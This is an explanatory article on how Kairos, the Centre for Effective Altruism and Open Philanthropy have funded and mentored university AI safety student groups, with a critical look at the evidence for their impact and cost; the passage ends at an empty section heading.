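# Kairos and the organizations that support university AI safety groups

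## Who supported university AI safety groups before Kairos?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence through technical research and policy. University AI safety groups are student-run clubs that teach the subject and help their members start careers in it. Many now get money and advice from Kairos, a nonprofit that Agustín Covarrubias and Neav Topaz formed in August 2024. The first groups started before then and relied on organizations whose support was designed for student groups in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most.

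Groups usually build their semester around an introductory fellowship, which is a beginner course. In 2022 the common choice was AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading program. Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, had first put together its curriculum in January 2021. *AI safety university groups* (2022) describes four to six students meeting a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading at home. Many students skipped the reading, so organizers later came to prefer having students read during the session, on paper, with dinner provided. Groups may also hold socials, paper discussions and talks, and share job openings. Most people who take the course don't stay involved afterwards. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, one group's organizers estimate that over 90% of their engaged members and organizers had taken the fellowship,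 but that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members.

The number of groups grew quickly. *AI safety university groups* counted 16 in 2022, compared with more than 80 EA groups, and a later update raised the figure to about 30 by that November. In October 2024, *AI Safety University Organizing* (Covarrubias and Ovic, 2024) put the number at about 70, up from nearly zero within a few years, and noted that many of the groups had come out of EA clubs. The counts may not be fully comparable, because the 2022 figure included EA clubs that ran substantial AI safety activities under their own name. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, the founders of a group at the University of British Columbia write that they had hoped to excite one to three students, but their events drew more than 30 people on average.

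### Help for new EA clubs

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports EA groups around the world, started its University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP) in 2021 for students who wanted to found an EA club and had never run one. CEA gave them a mentor with organizing experience, some training, a handbook on campus outreach and often a stipend.

Its autumn 2022 round was the largest for which CEA published a full account. *Retrospective* (Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon, 2023) reports that 63 groups in 21 countries completed it, with about 112 organizers, 104 of whom received a stipend. Mentors met organizers weekly for the first one to three months and every two weeks afterward. Fifty-eight organizers rated how likely they were to recommend the program to a new group, with an average of 9.04 out of 10.

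That score measures satisfaction among about half the participants, and doesn't measure any effect on their careers. CEA also asked organizers what their semester would have been like without UGAP. Of the 20 who replied, ten said it would have been the same or much the same. Six said they would not have run an introductory fellowship, and three said they would not have been organizers at all. Almost everyone said they would have felt less supported. CEA also asked how many members had become highly engaged in EA that semester, and organizers of 27 groups reported a total of 55 to 66. CEA thought organizers tended to overcount, and its own "very, very rough guess" was that 15 to 25 people had become engaged because the groups existed. That guess is about the effect of the groups, some of which would have existed without UGAP.

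UGAP was of limited use to students who cared mainly about AI, because it was a program for EA clubs. Some members moved on to AI safety, but they came to it through a course about EA. In one city, two fellows and an organizer were starting an AI safety hub. UGAP also suited beginners best. Perhaps a fifth of that autumn's participants had more experience than CEA had planned for, and several experienced organizers said that parts of the program did not help them.

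CEA had meanwhile tried more intensive support at a short list of "focus universities", where it funded and managed organizers, some of whom worked full-time as campus specialists. It closed this program in 2022, explaining that its team had tried to serve new groups, established groups at leading universities, and city and national groups all at once, and had served the established university groups least well. Full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's help at 4.2 out of 7 on average and other people's help at 5.1. CEA had introduced weekly remote management calls because organizers seemed to want them, but the calls were less useful than it had hoped. It also feared that by appearing to own the field it had discouraged others from experimenting. CEA kept UGAP and referred organizers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy.

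### Open Philanthropy's money

In 2022, the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) launched two fellowships that took over the funding part of CEA's closed program. The University Group Organizer Fellowship paid part-time and full-time organizers at any university and covered their groups' expenses. The Century Fellowship was far more selective and offered people early in their careers two years of support, including at least $100,000 a year. Open Philanthropy hoped to award some Century Fellowships to exceptional full-time organizers.

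Both were open to people whose groups had nothing to do with EA. In a question-and-answer post in August 2022, Bergal and Zabel, who ran the work at Open Philanthropy, explained why. Most people then working on the long-term future had arrived through EA's philosophical arguments and had spent years building that route for others. Zabel doubted that anyone starting afresh would choose it, since a student can think that human extinction would be terrible, and that AI might cause it, with "no fancy philosophy needed". EA's strong associations with cost-effectiveness and global poverty could also confuse students who came for AI. She expected groups to be strongest where the organizers knew and liked their subject, so a wider choice of subjects should produce more strong groups.

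The case for funding university groups came from a survey of people working on the projects that Open Philanthropy valued most. Respondents divided up the credit for their involvement, and EA groups received 6 to 7% of the credit given to EA-related sources. Student groups accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of that share, or roughly 4 to 5% of the credit given to EA-related sources, which is respectable for clubs run by volunteers and part-timers. In 2022 hardly any AI safety groups had alumni to survey, so the case for funding them rested on an analogy with EA groups.

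Zabel was open about what could go wrong:

- Generous pay might attract organizers who did not share the funder's goals, in a job whose results are hard to measure.
- The money might do more good elsewhere. She thought that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if it made a very strong group, in place of a median one, just 5 percentage points more likely. She was not sure the money would achieve that, and called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.
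- Paying students might look frivolous.
- Open Philanthropy might support organizers too slowly or too thinly, since it had fewer people assigned to the work than CEA had had.

The last of these worries matters most for what came later. Open Philanthropy offered no mentoring or retreats, and referred organizers to UGAP and other EA projects for both. Asya Bergal listed jobs that nobody clearly owned, including writing good resources for non-EA groups, running events for organizers, and finding people who could start new groups. An AI safety group with good organizers could therefore get a grant quite easily (the fellowship had funded 47 of the first 78 people it evaluated), but then find that most of the available advice was about running an EA club.

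By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.87 million to members of the organizer fellowship. The total covers EA, rationality and other groups at more than a hundred universities. There is no separate figure for AI safety, so the total is an upper limit on what the program had spent on AI safety groups.

### Who could still be paid after December 2024

In December 2024, Open Philanthropy narrowed the program. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that CEA would again handle all funding for EA groups, as it had before 2022. Open Philanthropy continued to fund groups on other subjects, chiefly AI safety, but under new stipend rules.

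The original post announced an end to stipends for student organizers without distinguishing undergraduates from graduate students. On January 21, 2025, Eli Rose called this an oversight and clarified that graduate students who organized non-EA groups could still receive stipends, because paying them for their time is less unusual and they tend to give up more by spending time on organizing. After the correction, the rules for new applications were as follows:

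| Applicant or expense | Open Philanthropy funding after December 31, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Undergraduate organizing an AI safety group part-time | No stipend |
| Graduate student organizing an AI safety group | Stipend available |
| Non-student working full-time on an AI safety group | Funding available |
| AI safety group's costs, such as food and retreats | Funding available |
| EA group, for organizers' time or for costs | None; apply to CEA |

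Undergraduates who had applied before the deadline could still be paid, in most cases until the end of the academic year. Open Philanthropy had previously advertised a part-time rate of $25 to $32 an hour in the United States for anyone who was not an undergraduate, compared with $21 to $27 for undergraduates. Rose did not say whether a recent graduate who organized for a few hours a week would still qualify.

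Rose described the decision to stop paying undergraduates as a close one. Organizers had told Open Philanthropy that stipends made them more motivated and led them to work more hours, but that other students often disapproved of the payments. Critics immediately questioned whether this concern about the groups' reputation was a good reason to end the stipends.

Rose also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's staff did not focus on student groups and had little contact with organizers beyond the applications. He gave this as a reason for returning the EA groups to CEA. It applied equally to the AI safety groups, but no organization was yet ready to take over their funding.

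### From a CEA pilot to a separate organization

CEA had noticed that established groups also wanted help, and by early 2023 it was piloting an Organizer Support Program (OSP) for them. OSP provided a mentor for at least three weeks, plus workshops and templates, but no stipend. In late 2023, CEA merged UGAP into OSP and stopped guaranteeing stipends to organizers of new EA groups.

In 2023 CEA accepted "a few AI safety groups" into OSP as a trial to find out whether its mentoring helped them. CEA said it was aware of the branding problem of an EA charity supporting such groups. The trial was invitation-only, and experienced AI safety organizers helped design it.

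CEA then decided to hire someone to build a proper version, and that December Covarrubias (2023) set out a plan for the job in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*. He saw dozens of active groups and dozens of organizations doing some field-building (work that brings people into a field), but no one coordinating the early part of the path into AI safety careers. CEA had stepped in mostly because nobody else had. He thought groups lacked specialized support above all, and his first aim was to give AI safety groups the same level of help that EA groups already had.

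Some of that could be copied. A website of resources for new organizers, modeled on CEA's site for EA groups, would take one person about two months at a third of their time. Other needs had no EA equivalent. Members of AI safety groups need technical training, and advice for organizers goes out of date quickly. For example, *AI safety university groups* suggested in 2022 that groups leave the words "existential risk" out of their publicity to seem more mainstream. When organizers voted on the question two years later, nine agreed that advertising should mention catastrophic risks explicitly, and hardly anyone disagreed.

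The EA label was also a problem. Covarrubias wanted to reach students outside EA and believed this required a separate name and public identity. Organizers disagreed about how much distance to keep from EA. Some feared that students curious about AI would avoid anything connected with EA, while others valued the motivation and shared organizers that the connection brought. In the same vote, only three or four thought joint socials with the campus EA club were fine, and nine did not.

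The plan is less convincing on whether the groups were worth this effort. Covarrubias cited early evidence that this kind of field-building was particularly cost-effective, but a few pages later he called the most detailed models of its impact "still pretty simplistic" and suspected that they missed important effects of university groups. He proposed to build better ones himself. So the decision to create a new organization came before there was good evidence about what the groups achieved, and Covarrubias was about to take the job the plan described.

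Under the plan, the new project would provide mentoring, resources and coordination but no money, and it would leave CEA within about six months. Its main program, which Covarrubias called the Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP), would take over OSP's system of applications and mentors, recruit beyond EA, and perhaps add some training in machine learning.

Organizers had some help from outside CEA in these years. A project called AI Safety Hub offered new groups calls and introductions in 2022. Constellation, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, ran a small retreat called OASIS, where organizers of leading groups planned their semesters. About 15 organizers attended the third OASIS workshop in August 2024, where the votes on advertising and joint socials took place. These workshops let experienced organizers compare their experiences, but they were much too small and infrequent to guide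 a student starting a group alone.

The separation from CEA went roughly to schedule. CEA hired Covarrubias in February 2024, and in June it opened applications for FSP, which *Launch and grow your university group* (2024) introduced as a sister program to OSP. At the start of August, Covarrubias and Topaz left to form Kairos. CEA said in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (2024) that it let the work go to concentrate on EA groups that are not tied to any single cause. The first round of FSP after the separation accepted 35 people from 31 groups. For another year, those organizers had to go to Kairos for a mentor and to Open Philanthropy for money. In July 2025, Open Philanthropy handed responsibility for funding most AI safety groups to Kairos, saying that Kairos was better placed to give organizers the active support they had benefited from.

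## What does Kairos give student organizers?

Agustín Covarrubias and Neav Topaz announced Kairos in October 2024, after running it for almost three months. In *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024), they presented it as the new home of two existing programs: FSP, the mentoring program for organizers that had started at CEA, and SPAR, a part-time remote program that pairs newcomers with researchers for three-month projects.

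In FSP, a mentor spent three weeks helping an organizer choose a strategy and plan the semester, and most organizers then kept their mentor until the semester ended. To pay for this work, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $886,285, which Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* dates to October 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, says the grant was for advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring for AI safety groups. A second grant, of $195,000 for general support, followed in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*. When Kairos advertised for a third employee in 2025, its two founders were supporting a network of about 50 groups and also running SPAR.

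### One program for money and advice

Open Philanthropy had wanted for some time to pass its small grant programs to other organizations, but had seen no clear candidate to take on the AI safety groups. By July 2025 it thought Kairos had a strong team and a substantial record with organizers, and it closed its own program. It said it still considered the groups' work extremely valuable.

The Pathfinder Fellowship replaced both FSP and Open Philanthropy's organizer fellowship. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) expected a small organization to tailor its support to each group more closely than Open Philanthropy could. They promised groups about as much money as before and a similar standard for admission, with slightly different criteria.

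Anyone who helps lead a university AI safety group, or plans to found one, may apply from any country. Topaz set out the conditions for the round that closed in November 2025. The group can be for undergraduates or graduate students, and it can focus on technical safety, policy, security or the welfare of AI systems. Applicants need a strong interest in AI safety and must know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. They do not need experience running a group.

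The Pathfinder application takes about an hour. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* requires basic information, written answers to open questions and recorded answers to two short questions. *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '25!* required only one recording. Each organizer applies separately, and Kairos recommends that all of a group's main organizers apply. Staff make most decisions without a call.

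### What the mentor does

Kairos pairs each fellow with someone who has usually organized a group for at least a year. Under the 2025 terms in Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor*, the pair had three weekly one-hour calls, then "monthly or bimonthly" calls for as long as both wanted to continue. Mentors earned $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. They also checked in with Kairos staff about once a month.

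Kairos offers student organizers less contact than CEA's UGAP offered new EA clubs in 2022. It concentrates its calls at the start, when an organizer is deciding what the group will do that semester.

Kairos collects the languages that mentors and fellows speak to help match them. In *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder*, prospective mentors could also state a preference for certain groups, such as very new groups, policy groups or groups in poorer countries, and had to record a short, unscripted answer on what a group's main priorities should be. Kairos especially wanted senior mentors, who generally take four or more fellows each, and it attributed much of the program's value to them, so the quality of the advice depends heavily on a few people. Many organizers have been mentors and fellows at the same time. This increases the supply of mentors and keeps the advice current, but it also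 means that some mentors are still learning the job.

Fellows also get some help outside the calls. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* lists workshops on campus outreach, involving graduate students and running courses in person. There is a Slack workspace, and Kairos arranges informal video calls between organizers. Fellows can also use the AI Safety Groups Resource Center, which has dozens of articles on building and managing a group. Organizers of the leading groups may get a place at the OASIS workshops, which Kairos now runs.

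On its site, Kairos quotes an organizer at Durham University who valued getting feedback on a new activity at every stage, from the first idea to the evaluation afterward. Another organizer, at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, believed their group would not exist without the program. Kairos chose these comments, so they show what a good mentor can do for a group but not how often that happens.

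### How a group gets and spends its money

Under the 2025 terms, each group in the fellowship receives an initial $500. The fellow then drafts a budget with the mentor's help, and Kairos uses it to decide on longer-term funding. The money can cover food, rooms, speakers and computing time for technical projects.

Most student groups are not legal entities, since registering as a university club does not create a company or charity. Open Philanthropy had paid grants into organizers' bank accounts, which complicated their taxes. Kairos instead uses the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) as a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds and spends money on a group's behalf. The organizer gets a card with a spending cap. Kairos expected this to be quicker and to make spending easier to track. A group that has its own legal entity receives a grant instead.

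Some graduate students can also get a stipend for the time they spend organizing. When Pathfinder opened, Kairos had not decided how to pay them, and thought BERI might hire them as contractors or employees. Kairos offers no stipend to undergraduates, following a rule Open Philanthropy introduced in December 2024.

Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants* describes a faster route to funding that doesn't require mentoring, for organizers who have already been through FSP or Pathfinder and for groups in exceptional circumstances. They can apply at any time with a budget for a semester or a year, and can request extra money for a single event such as a hackathon. Newcomers usually have to complete Pathfinder first.

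Kairos' spring 2026 form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, covered the group's goals, planned activities and budget. Kairos also asked how many graduate students would spend at least 15 hours a week on organizing, excluding research time. Applicants could choose whether to let Kairos share their details with organizations that were recruiting, and Kairos promised not to hold a refusal against them.

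Kairos first promised a decision on funding applications within a month. For spring 2026, it promised that applications received by November 23 would be processed by February 2, ten weeks later and after the start of term at many universities. Applicants could give an earlier date by which they needed the money, so some may have waited less.

### A year in an invented group

Ilse and her group are invented, but the dates and terms come from Kairos. She is a second-year undergraduate at a Dutch university that has no AI safety group. In July 2026 she and Bram, a doctoral student, each spend an hour on the application and record their two answers. Kairos accepts them both on August 3. They confirm by August 6 and join the opening event on August 7.

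Ilse's mentor ran a group in Germany for two years. In their three August calls, they decide to focus on an introductory fellowship for twelve students and leave talks and socials for later. Dinner at seven weekly sessions, at $6 a person, costs $504. That uses up the starting money, so posters, a speaker's train fare and a second course have to go into the budget. Once Kairos approves the budget, Ilse pays with the BERI card and never has to advance her own money.

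She earns nothing for this. Bram might get a stipend, but only if he gives the group about 15 hours a week, which is a lot for someone writing a thesis. The course will be over by December. Organizers of another group reported that fewer than 20% of their fellows became engaged members. If this group does about as well, one or two of the twelve will stay.

Ilse now feels able to manage without a mentor, so by November she has applied for a spring Support Grant, with an additional request for an April hackathon. If Kairos follows the previous winter's timetable, she might not hear back until February. By the summer of 2027, she will have organized for a year and can apply to be a mentor.

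Some of these terms may have changed by Ilse's year. Ogar (2026) reposted the July 2026 call, as *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*, on a website that lists opportunities for young people. The conditions for applicants, the funding for activities and the stipends for graduate students match those of 2025, but the repost gives no starting sum. The $500, the card and the 15 hours all come from the 2025 documents.

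### Looking for founders

Pathfinder helps students who have already decided to run a group and have heard of Kairos. In July 2026 a separate team, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, set out with funding from Kairos to find students who had not heard of Kairos or decided to run a group. Its leaders, Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, each founded a university group. A Kairos employee, Jeremy Kintana, advises them, as does Tzu Kit Chan, who has helped start or mentor more than 50 groups.

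They begin their case by reporting that only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States have an AI safety group. Even among the top 30, they write, about 200,000 students attend a university without one. They compiled the data by hand and published a list of 36 priority institutions, including Duke, Johns Hopkins, and small colleges such as Grinnell.

Chin and Rodskog think founders are rare because a student has to get past several obstacles without help. The student must have heard of AI safety even though their university has no group to introduce it. They must also know that support such as Pathfinder exists, which students usually learn from a conference, a personal recommendation or a lot of reading online. Then they must be willing to speak in public and become known on campus as the AI safety person, usually alone. Founding a group also takes many hours, and the students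 best suited to it tend to be busy with other ambitious plans.

The team searches LinkedIn, Reddit, Discord servers and similar places for likely candidates, and invites anyone to refer a student. It then holds a 20-minute call, which the student doesn't need to prepare for, to find out whether the student shares the project's aims, understands AI safety, takes initiative and has time. The team helps promising students find co-founders, build a website, plan a strategy and apply to Pathfinder. For a few groups, it may also do some of the organizing itself or send volunteers from other groups to do it.

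The count shows where groups are missing, but not why. Chin and Rodskog call it their "central bet" that capable founders already exist at these universities. A university could also lack a group because too few students are interested. Removing the obstacles to starting a group also removes a test of determination. A student who found the field alone and started a group without help has already shown the qualities that callers must now try to judge in 20 minutes. However, misjudging a founder does fairly little harm if the group closes after one semester, and Chin and Rodskog themselves say that a group's value depends on its quality.

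The first founders the AI Safety Seeding Initiative reached had less than a month to apply to Pathfinder before autumn applications closed on July 28, so autumn 2026 is a weak test of the initiative's method. The team started with the United States because its members knew American campuses and had limited capacity. It has since told a reader of its announcement that it is moving toward working globally.

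### From three employees to $50 million

Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026). However, FSP accepted 35 organizers in its first round after leaving CEA, and the program has roughly tripled in the two years since. In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries.

Counts of groups are harder to compare. In a job advertisement that same autumn, Kairos credited Pathfinder with growing the worldwide network "from a few dozen to nearly 100" groups and with distributing more than $1.4 million in grants. But Covarrubias had put the number of groups at about 70 in October 2024, so much of the network existed before Pathfinder did. Split equally among 100 groups, $1.4 million would be $14,000 each, though actual grants probably varied widely because one graduate stipend can cost more than a year of dinners.

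For most of this time Kairos deliberately kept its staff small and preferred programs that could add participants at little extra cost. In late 2025 it called its small team "a feature, not a bug", and in January 2026 it still had three employees. It changed its approach in February, and by about September it had 12 employees and was aiming for 18 by the end of the year.

Kairos says it made the change because it had become more confident that it could carry out ambitious projects, more money was available, and it had changed its mind about which people the field lacked. Its founders and two colleagues explained the last reason in Kairos' *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, published in April 2026. By "generalists" they mean people who manage programs, run organizations or found new ones. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which would train 2,000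 to 2,500 people that year, and about seven programs for other roles, which would train around 300. Research jobs often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often drew five or fewer out of hundreds who applied.

The figure of around 300 comes mostly from public data. The estimate for research fellowships also draws on private information and extrapolates from numbers that end in late 2024. The hiring figures are based on Kairos's own experience and on anecdotes from unnamed organizations it knows. The article also advertised a new Kairos program for generalists. Running a good university group is the usual way into this kind of work, and Kairos counts Pathfinder among the seven programs, but the vast majority of Pathfinder fellows intend to become researchers. Kairos estimates that Pathfinder and a few places on another fellowship, Astra, together lead to only five to ten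 field-building hires a year.

Two later developments encouraged Kairos to expand further. It came to believe that its most promising participants start doing useful work within months, not the years it had once expected, and it cites this as the reason for putting more into university groups. SPAR also received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos thinks that many of the additional applications were weaker, but that the number of strong ones rose too.

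Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Kairos describes this as one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building so far. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's whole program for university organizers, including EA groups, had recommended about $5.87 million by April 2024. The new grant is for everything Kairos does, however, and university groups are only one part of that:

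- SPAR expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round, up from 309 in autumn 2025.
- The Generator Residency, which Kairos runs with Constellation, gives 15 to 30 generalists about three months, a budget and mentors to carry out projects of their own.
- The Global Challenges Project, which Topaz announced in November 2025 that Kairos was taking over, holds three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity.
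- Kairos Labs, due to start in early 2027, will help people found new organizations.

Kairos will also have a team for short-term projects and another that helps employers find candidates. It has not published how the $50 million is divided among these programs. Two of the ten jobs it advertised with the grant were for university groups, which gives a rough idea of its priorities. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), updated on November 4, lists two programs that the Generator Residency has produced: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

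The main change for groups is that Pathfinder will have its own staff. The *Head of Groups* will allocate money among groups and decide which programs to start, expand or stop. The *Generalist, Groups* will handle Pathfinder's mentoring, grants and communications and help start groups at new universities. Kairos also wants to pay regional organizers who each serve several groups, and to set up residencies where organizers can learn from other groups and help them. It plans to support more student-run events.

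Some of this resembles the support that CEA scaled back in 2022, after finding that it had stretched one team across too many kinds of group. Kairos intends to serve a similar range of groups. It has far more money and a network of experienced mentors, but its new team will also have to divide its attention among them.

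## Do the groups bring capable people into the field, and at what cost?

In 2022, when few AI safety groups existed, organizers were already debating whether the groups made sense. *AI safety university groups* argued for them. *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site, lists the post's author as "mic", probably Michael Chen of Georgia Tech's EA group. *The Tree of Life* credits Chen's plans as an inspiration for Stanford's AI safety group.

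Chen argued that universities are a good place to look for talent because students are still choosing careers, and the vast majority, including those interested in AI, have never heard of AI safety. Reaching them also takes little work. An organizer could spend a couple of hours advertising an online course taught by someone else, or run the course locally with a published curriculum and a facilitator guide. At Georgia Tech, 33 students took the course between February and April 2022. About 30 of them had never been involved with the EA group, and about 15 planned to work in AI safety afterward.

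Earlier that year, another organizer had argued on the same site that university community building was a poor fit for AI safety. Fewer than 1% of a club's members would ever get a job in the field, the organizer wrote, and it is hard to sustain a community around work that almost none of its members can do. Recent research openings at Anthropic, an AI company, and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had attracted about a hundred applicants per place. The critic thought that most of them were underqualified, and that both employers would have hired more people if more had been good enough. The critic also argued that student clubs inherently spend much of their time on things other than building skills, so more clubs would mostly produce more underqualified applicants. The critic wanted organizers to leave their clubs and work on recruitment instead, and thought that a shared online course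 and skills workshops for students from several universities could do most of what a good club does with far less of the organizers' time.

A Georgia Tech organizer replied that the job advertisements listed almost no firm requirements, so the rejection rate was weak evidence of how good a candidate had to be. General AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get. The organizer liked the idea of shared workshops but thought students engage more with something local and in person.

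Neither side had much evidence. Chen's figure of 15 is based on what students intended at the end of a course, and the critic's 1% was a guess. Much of what the critic wanted now exists alongside the clubs. By 2024 the organizers of leading groups agreed that members who wanted research experience should generally go to SPAR or a similar program, which left the groups free to do what only a local club can do. People still disagree about whether the students who take this route would have reached the field without a club.

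### What people in the field say influenced them

Supporters of the groups often cite a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) reports answers from 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of research, policy and field-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers. When asked to name the four most important influences on their career path, with no suggested answers, 82 people (25%) listed a university group. The next most common answers were the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%), EA conferences (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky (11%).

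The AI Safety Seeding Initiative cites this survey as showing that university groups were "the single most common career influence". The groups did rank first, but three-quarters of the respondents did not list one. Someone who listed a group among four influences may also give it little of the credit. In Open Philanthropy's earlier survey, student groups received only about 4 to 5% of the credit that went to EA-related sources.

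Bergal cautions that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do field-building themselves, and that respondents knew who was asking, which may have made them think of programs that Open Philanthropy funded. She also notes that the answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when many more people entered AI safety through EA than do now. The dates matter a lot for Kairos because AI safety groups were so rare then that most of the 82 people probably had an EA group in mind. The survey is decent evidence that student clubs can change careers, but weak evidence about clubs that focus on AI from the start.

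Everyone in the survey was also already in the field or close to it. Their answers can't reveal how many students passed through a group and left, or what the 82 would have done without one. Bergal's interviews give some idea of how much the second answer can vary:

- Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club and made most of his close friends there. At a club retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and he thinks their conversation probably led to his job at Redwood.
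- Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, got to know people through Oxford's EA group who took AI safety seriously. Brewer thought this had brought the decision forward by perhaps six months.

Bergal says she partly cherry-picked her interviewees. Her team also funds university groups, and in the same post she encourages readers to apply for jobs at Kairos. She thinks there are "massive amounts of evidence" for its programs. Her interviews are vivid examples of that evidence, but they can't show how typical those examples are.

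 Her interviews are vivid examples of that evidence, but they can't show how typical it is.

### About 80 jobs

In September 2026, Kairos reported that about 80 people had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after going through its programs. Kairos used an AI agent to look up what past participants were doing. Staff then checked each person the agent found and confirmed that the employer met what Kairos considers a relatively high standard of commitment to AI safety or policy.

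Kairos calls the figure conservative, and it probably is as a count of jobs. The agent could easily miss someone with a common name or no public profile. The staff check would remove people included by mistake, but would not find those the agent had missed. The count also excludes part-time work and jobs at organizations that didn't meet the standard.

The figure is much harder to use for judging university groups. It covers all of Kairos's programs, including SPAR, and Kairos has not said how many of the 80 had been organizers. Pathfinder's participants are organizers, so an ordinary member who found a job would presumably be counted only after joining another Kairos program. The total therefore includes people who never belonged to a group and leaves out others whom a group helped.

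Kairos believes it was the main cause of a large fraction of these careers. It points out that its programs reach people early, that many of the 80 had dealt with no other AI safety program, and that it surveys participants before and after. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the programs had some effect. However, people who used only Kairos's programs might have used another if Kairos had not existed. SPAR also selects applicants for ability and interest, which would help them find jobs anyway. Surveys can show that participants' plans changed during a program, but without a comparison group they can't separate the program's effect from the effect of AI news in the same months.

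Such choices made a large difference in a study of a smaller program. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) estimated how many participants had become safety researchers because of the camp. Arb thought its survey probably overstated the rate, since people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to reply. If none of the people who didn't reply had become researchers because of the camp, the rate was 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable estimate and expected 5 to 10% from future camps. Its preferred estimate was about five times the lowest, even though Arb knew how many people had taken part. Kairos's announcement doesn't give the total number of participants, so readers can't calculate a rate from it.

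### How soon they start

Kairos now expects people to need around five to nine months before they do useful work, down from one to three years. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency. Some people have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to move into the field.

The new estimate covers only the most promising participants, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. It excludes most organizers and the members of their groups. It may also be too low for the participants it covers, because recent participants who are already doing useful work must have been quick, and slower people from the same intake are not yet in the figures. Kairos does not say whether it corrected for this.

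Other estimates vary with the student. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one person said they had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year. An organizer familiar with the University of Chicago's group thought that even an impressive first-year student with no research experience would need at least three years to reach a good research organization. A first project with the group might save about one of those years. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* recommends that groups prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers, who could have an effect within two or three years.

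Speed matters more if AI systems are about to take over much of the research. Another participant in the same discussion guessed that half the people who start studying AI safety seriously in the next year might never catch up with AI at research. The commenter accepted that this applied much less to policy and communications.

### Whom the groups let in

The recruits' ability depends partly on whom the groups admit. The best record of organizers' views on this is *AI Safety University Organizing*, which drew on 13 groups. It began in June 2024 with an online meeting of 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities. Over the next two months, organizers at 11 universities were asked to review their own groups, and seven sent reviews. At the OASIS workshop that August, organizers voted on 21 claims, most of them from those reviews, and discussed eight.

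They voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half the applicants to an introductory fellowship. In discussion they preferred a minimum standard to a fixed acceptance rate, and assumed that a group had plenty of applicants to choose from. But they voted 9 to 3 against choosing talent over motivation. The example on the ballot was a technical course turning away a highly motivated student with no experience in computer science or machine learning.

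The votes suggest that organizers wanted to be strict mainly about commitment. This makes sense if students can learn the skills later, in a program such as SPAR, and if enthusiasm is harder to teach. It is harder to explain if the field is short of skill, as the critic had argued in 2022. In practice, some groups had begun to require a machine learning course and at least two years of university, while others stayed fairly open. Organizers also struggled to attract graduate students, who could start research soonest.

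The organizers wanted advertising to mention catastrophic risk explicitly, but they voted 8 to 3.5 (some cast half votes) against being "as truthful as possible", including about how bad things might be. Because the statement combined honesty with how bad things might be, those who voted against it may only have wanted to avoid frightening newcomers.

These votes are opinions, like the high ratings that organizers gave UGAP. Nobody compared the later careers of students admitted under different rules. The voters also came from some of the leading groups, and rejecting half the applicants would not suit a new club that gets only eight applications.

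### What one more person costs

A program adds someone to the field only if that person would not have come otherwise. Its cost per added person is therefore:

> spending ÷ (placements × share who would not have come otherwise)

Suppose a program spends $1 million and ten of its participants get jobs in the field. If 30% of them would not have entered the field otherwise, the program has added three people at about $333,000 each. If the share is 70%, it has added seven at about $143,000 each. Kairos advertises senior jobs with base salaries of $140,000 to $195,000 outside the most expensive cities, so the higher cost per person is about two years of one such salary. That could still be worth spending on someone who stays in the field for a decade.

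Kairos's published totals can't yet go into this formula. Its new $50 million grant pays for the next two years, but its 80 placements happened on earlier, much smaller budgets, so dividing one by the other to get $625,000 per placement is meaningless. The earlier budgets are hard to reconstruct for the groups alone, because Open Philanthropy paid many groups directly until July 2025 and Kairos also spent money on SPAR. The number of placements from groups is also missing, as is the share of those people who would not have entered the field otherwise.

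The formula is also a simplification. It would count Brewer's six months as either a whole person or nothing, when the real gain lies in between. Undergraduates organize without pay, so the program's costs leave out their hours, which they could have spent on research or coursework. A new recruit may also take a job that another good applicant would have filled, though this is more likely in research than in the management and organizational roles that Kairos finds hard to fill. Finally, the formula counts every placement as a benefit, despite the worry that some trainees will end up helping AI companies build more powerful systems.

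### A model of the benefits

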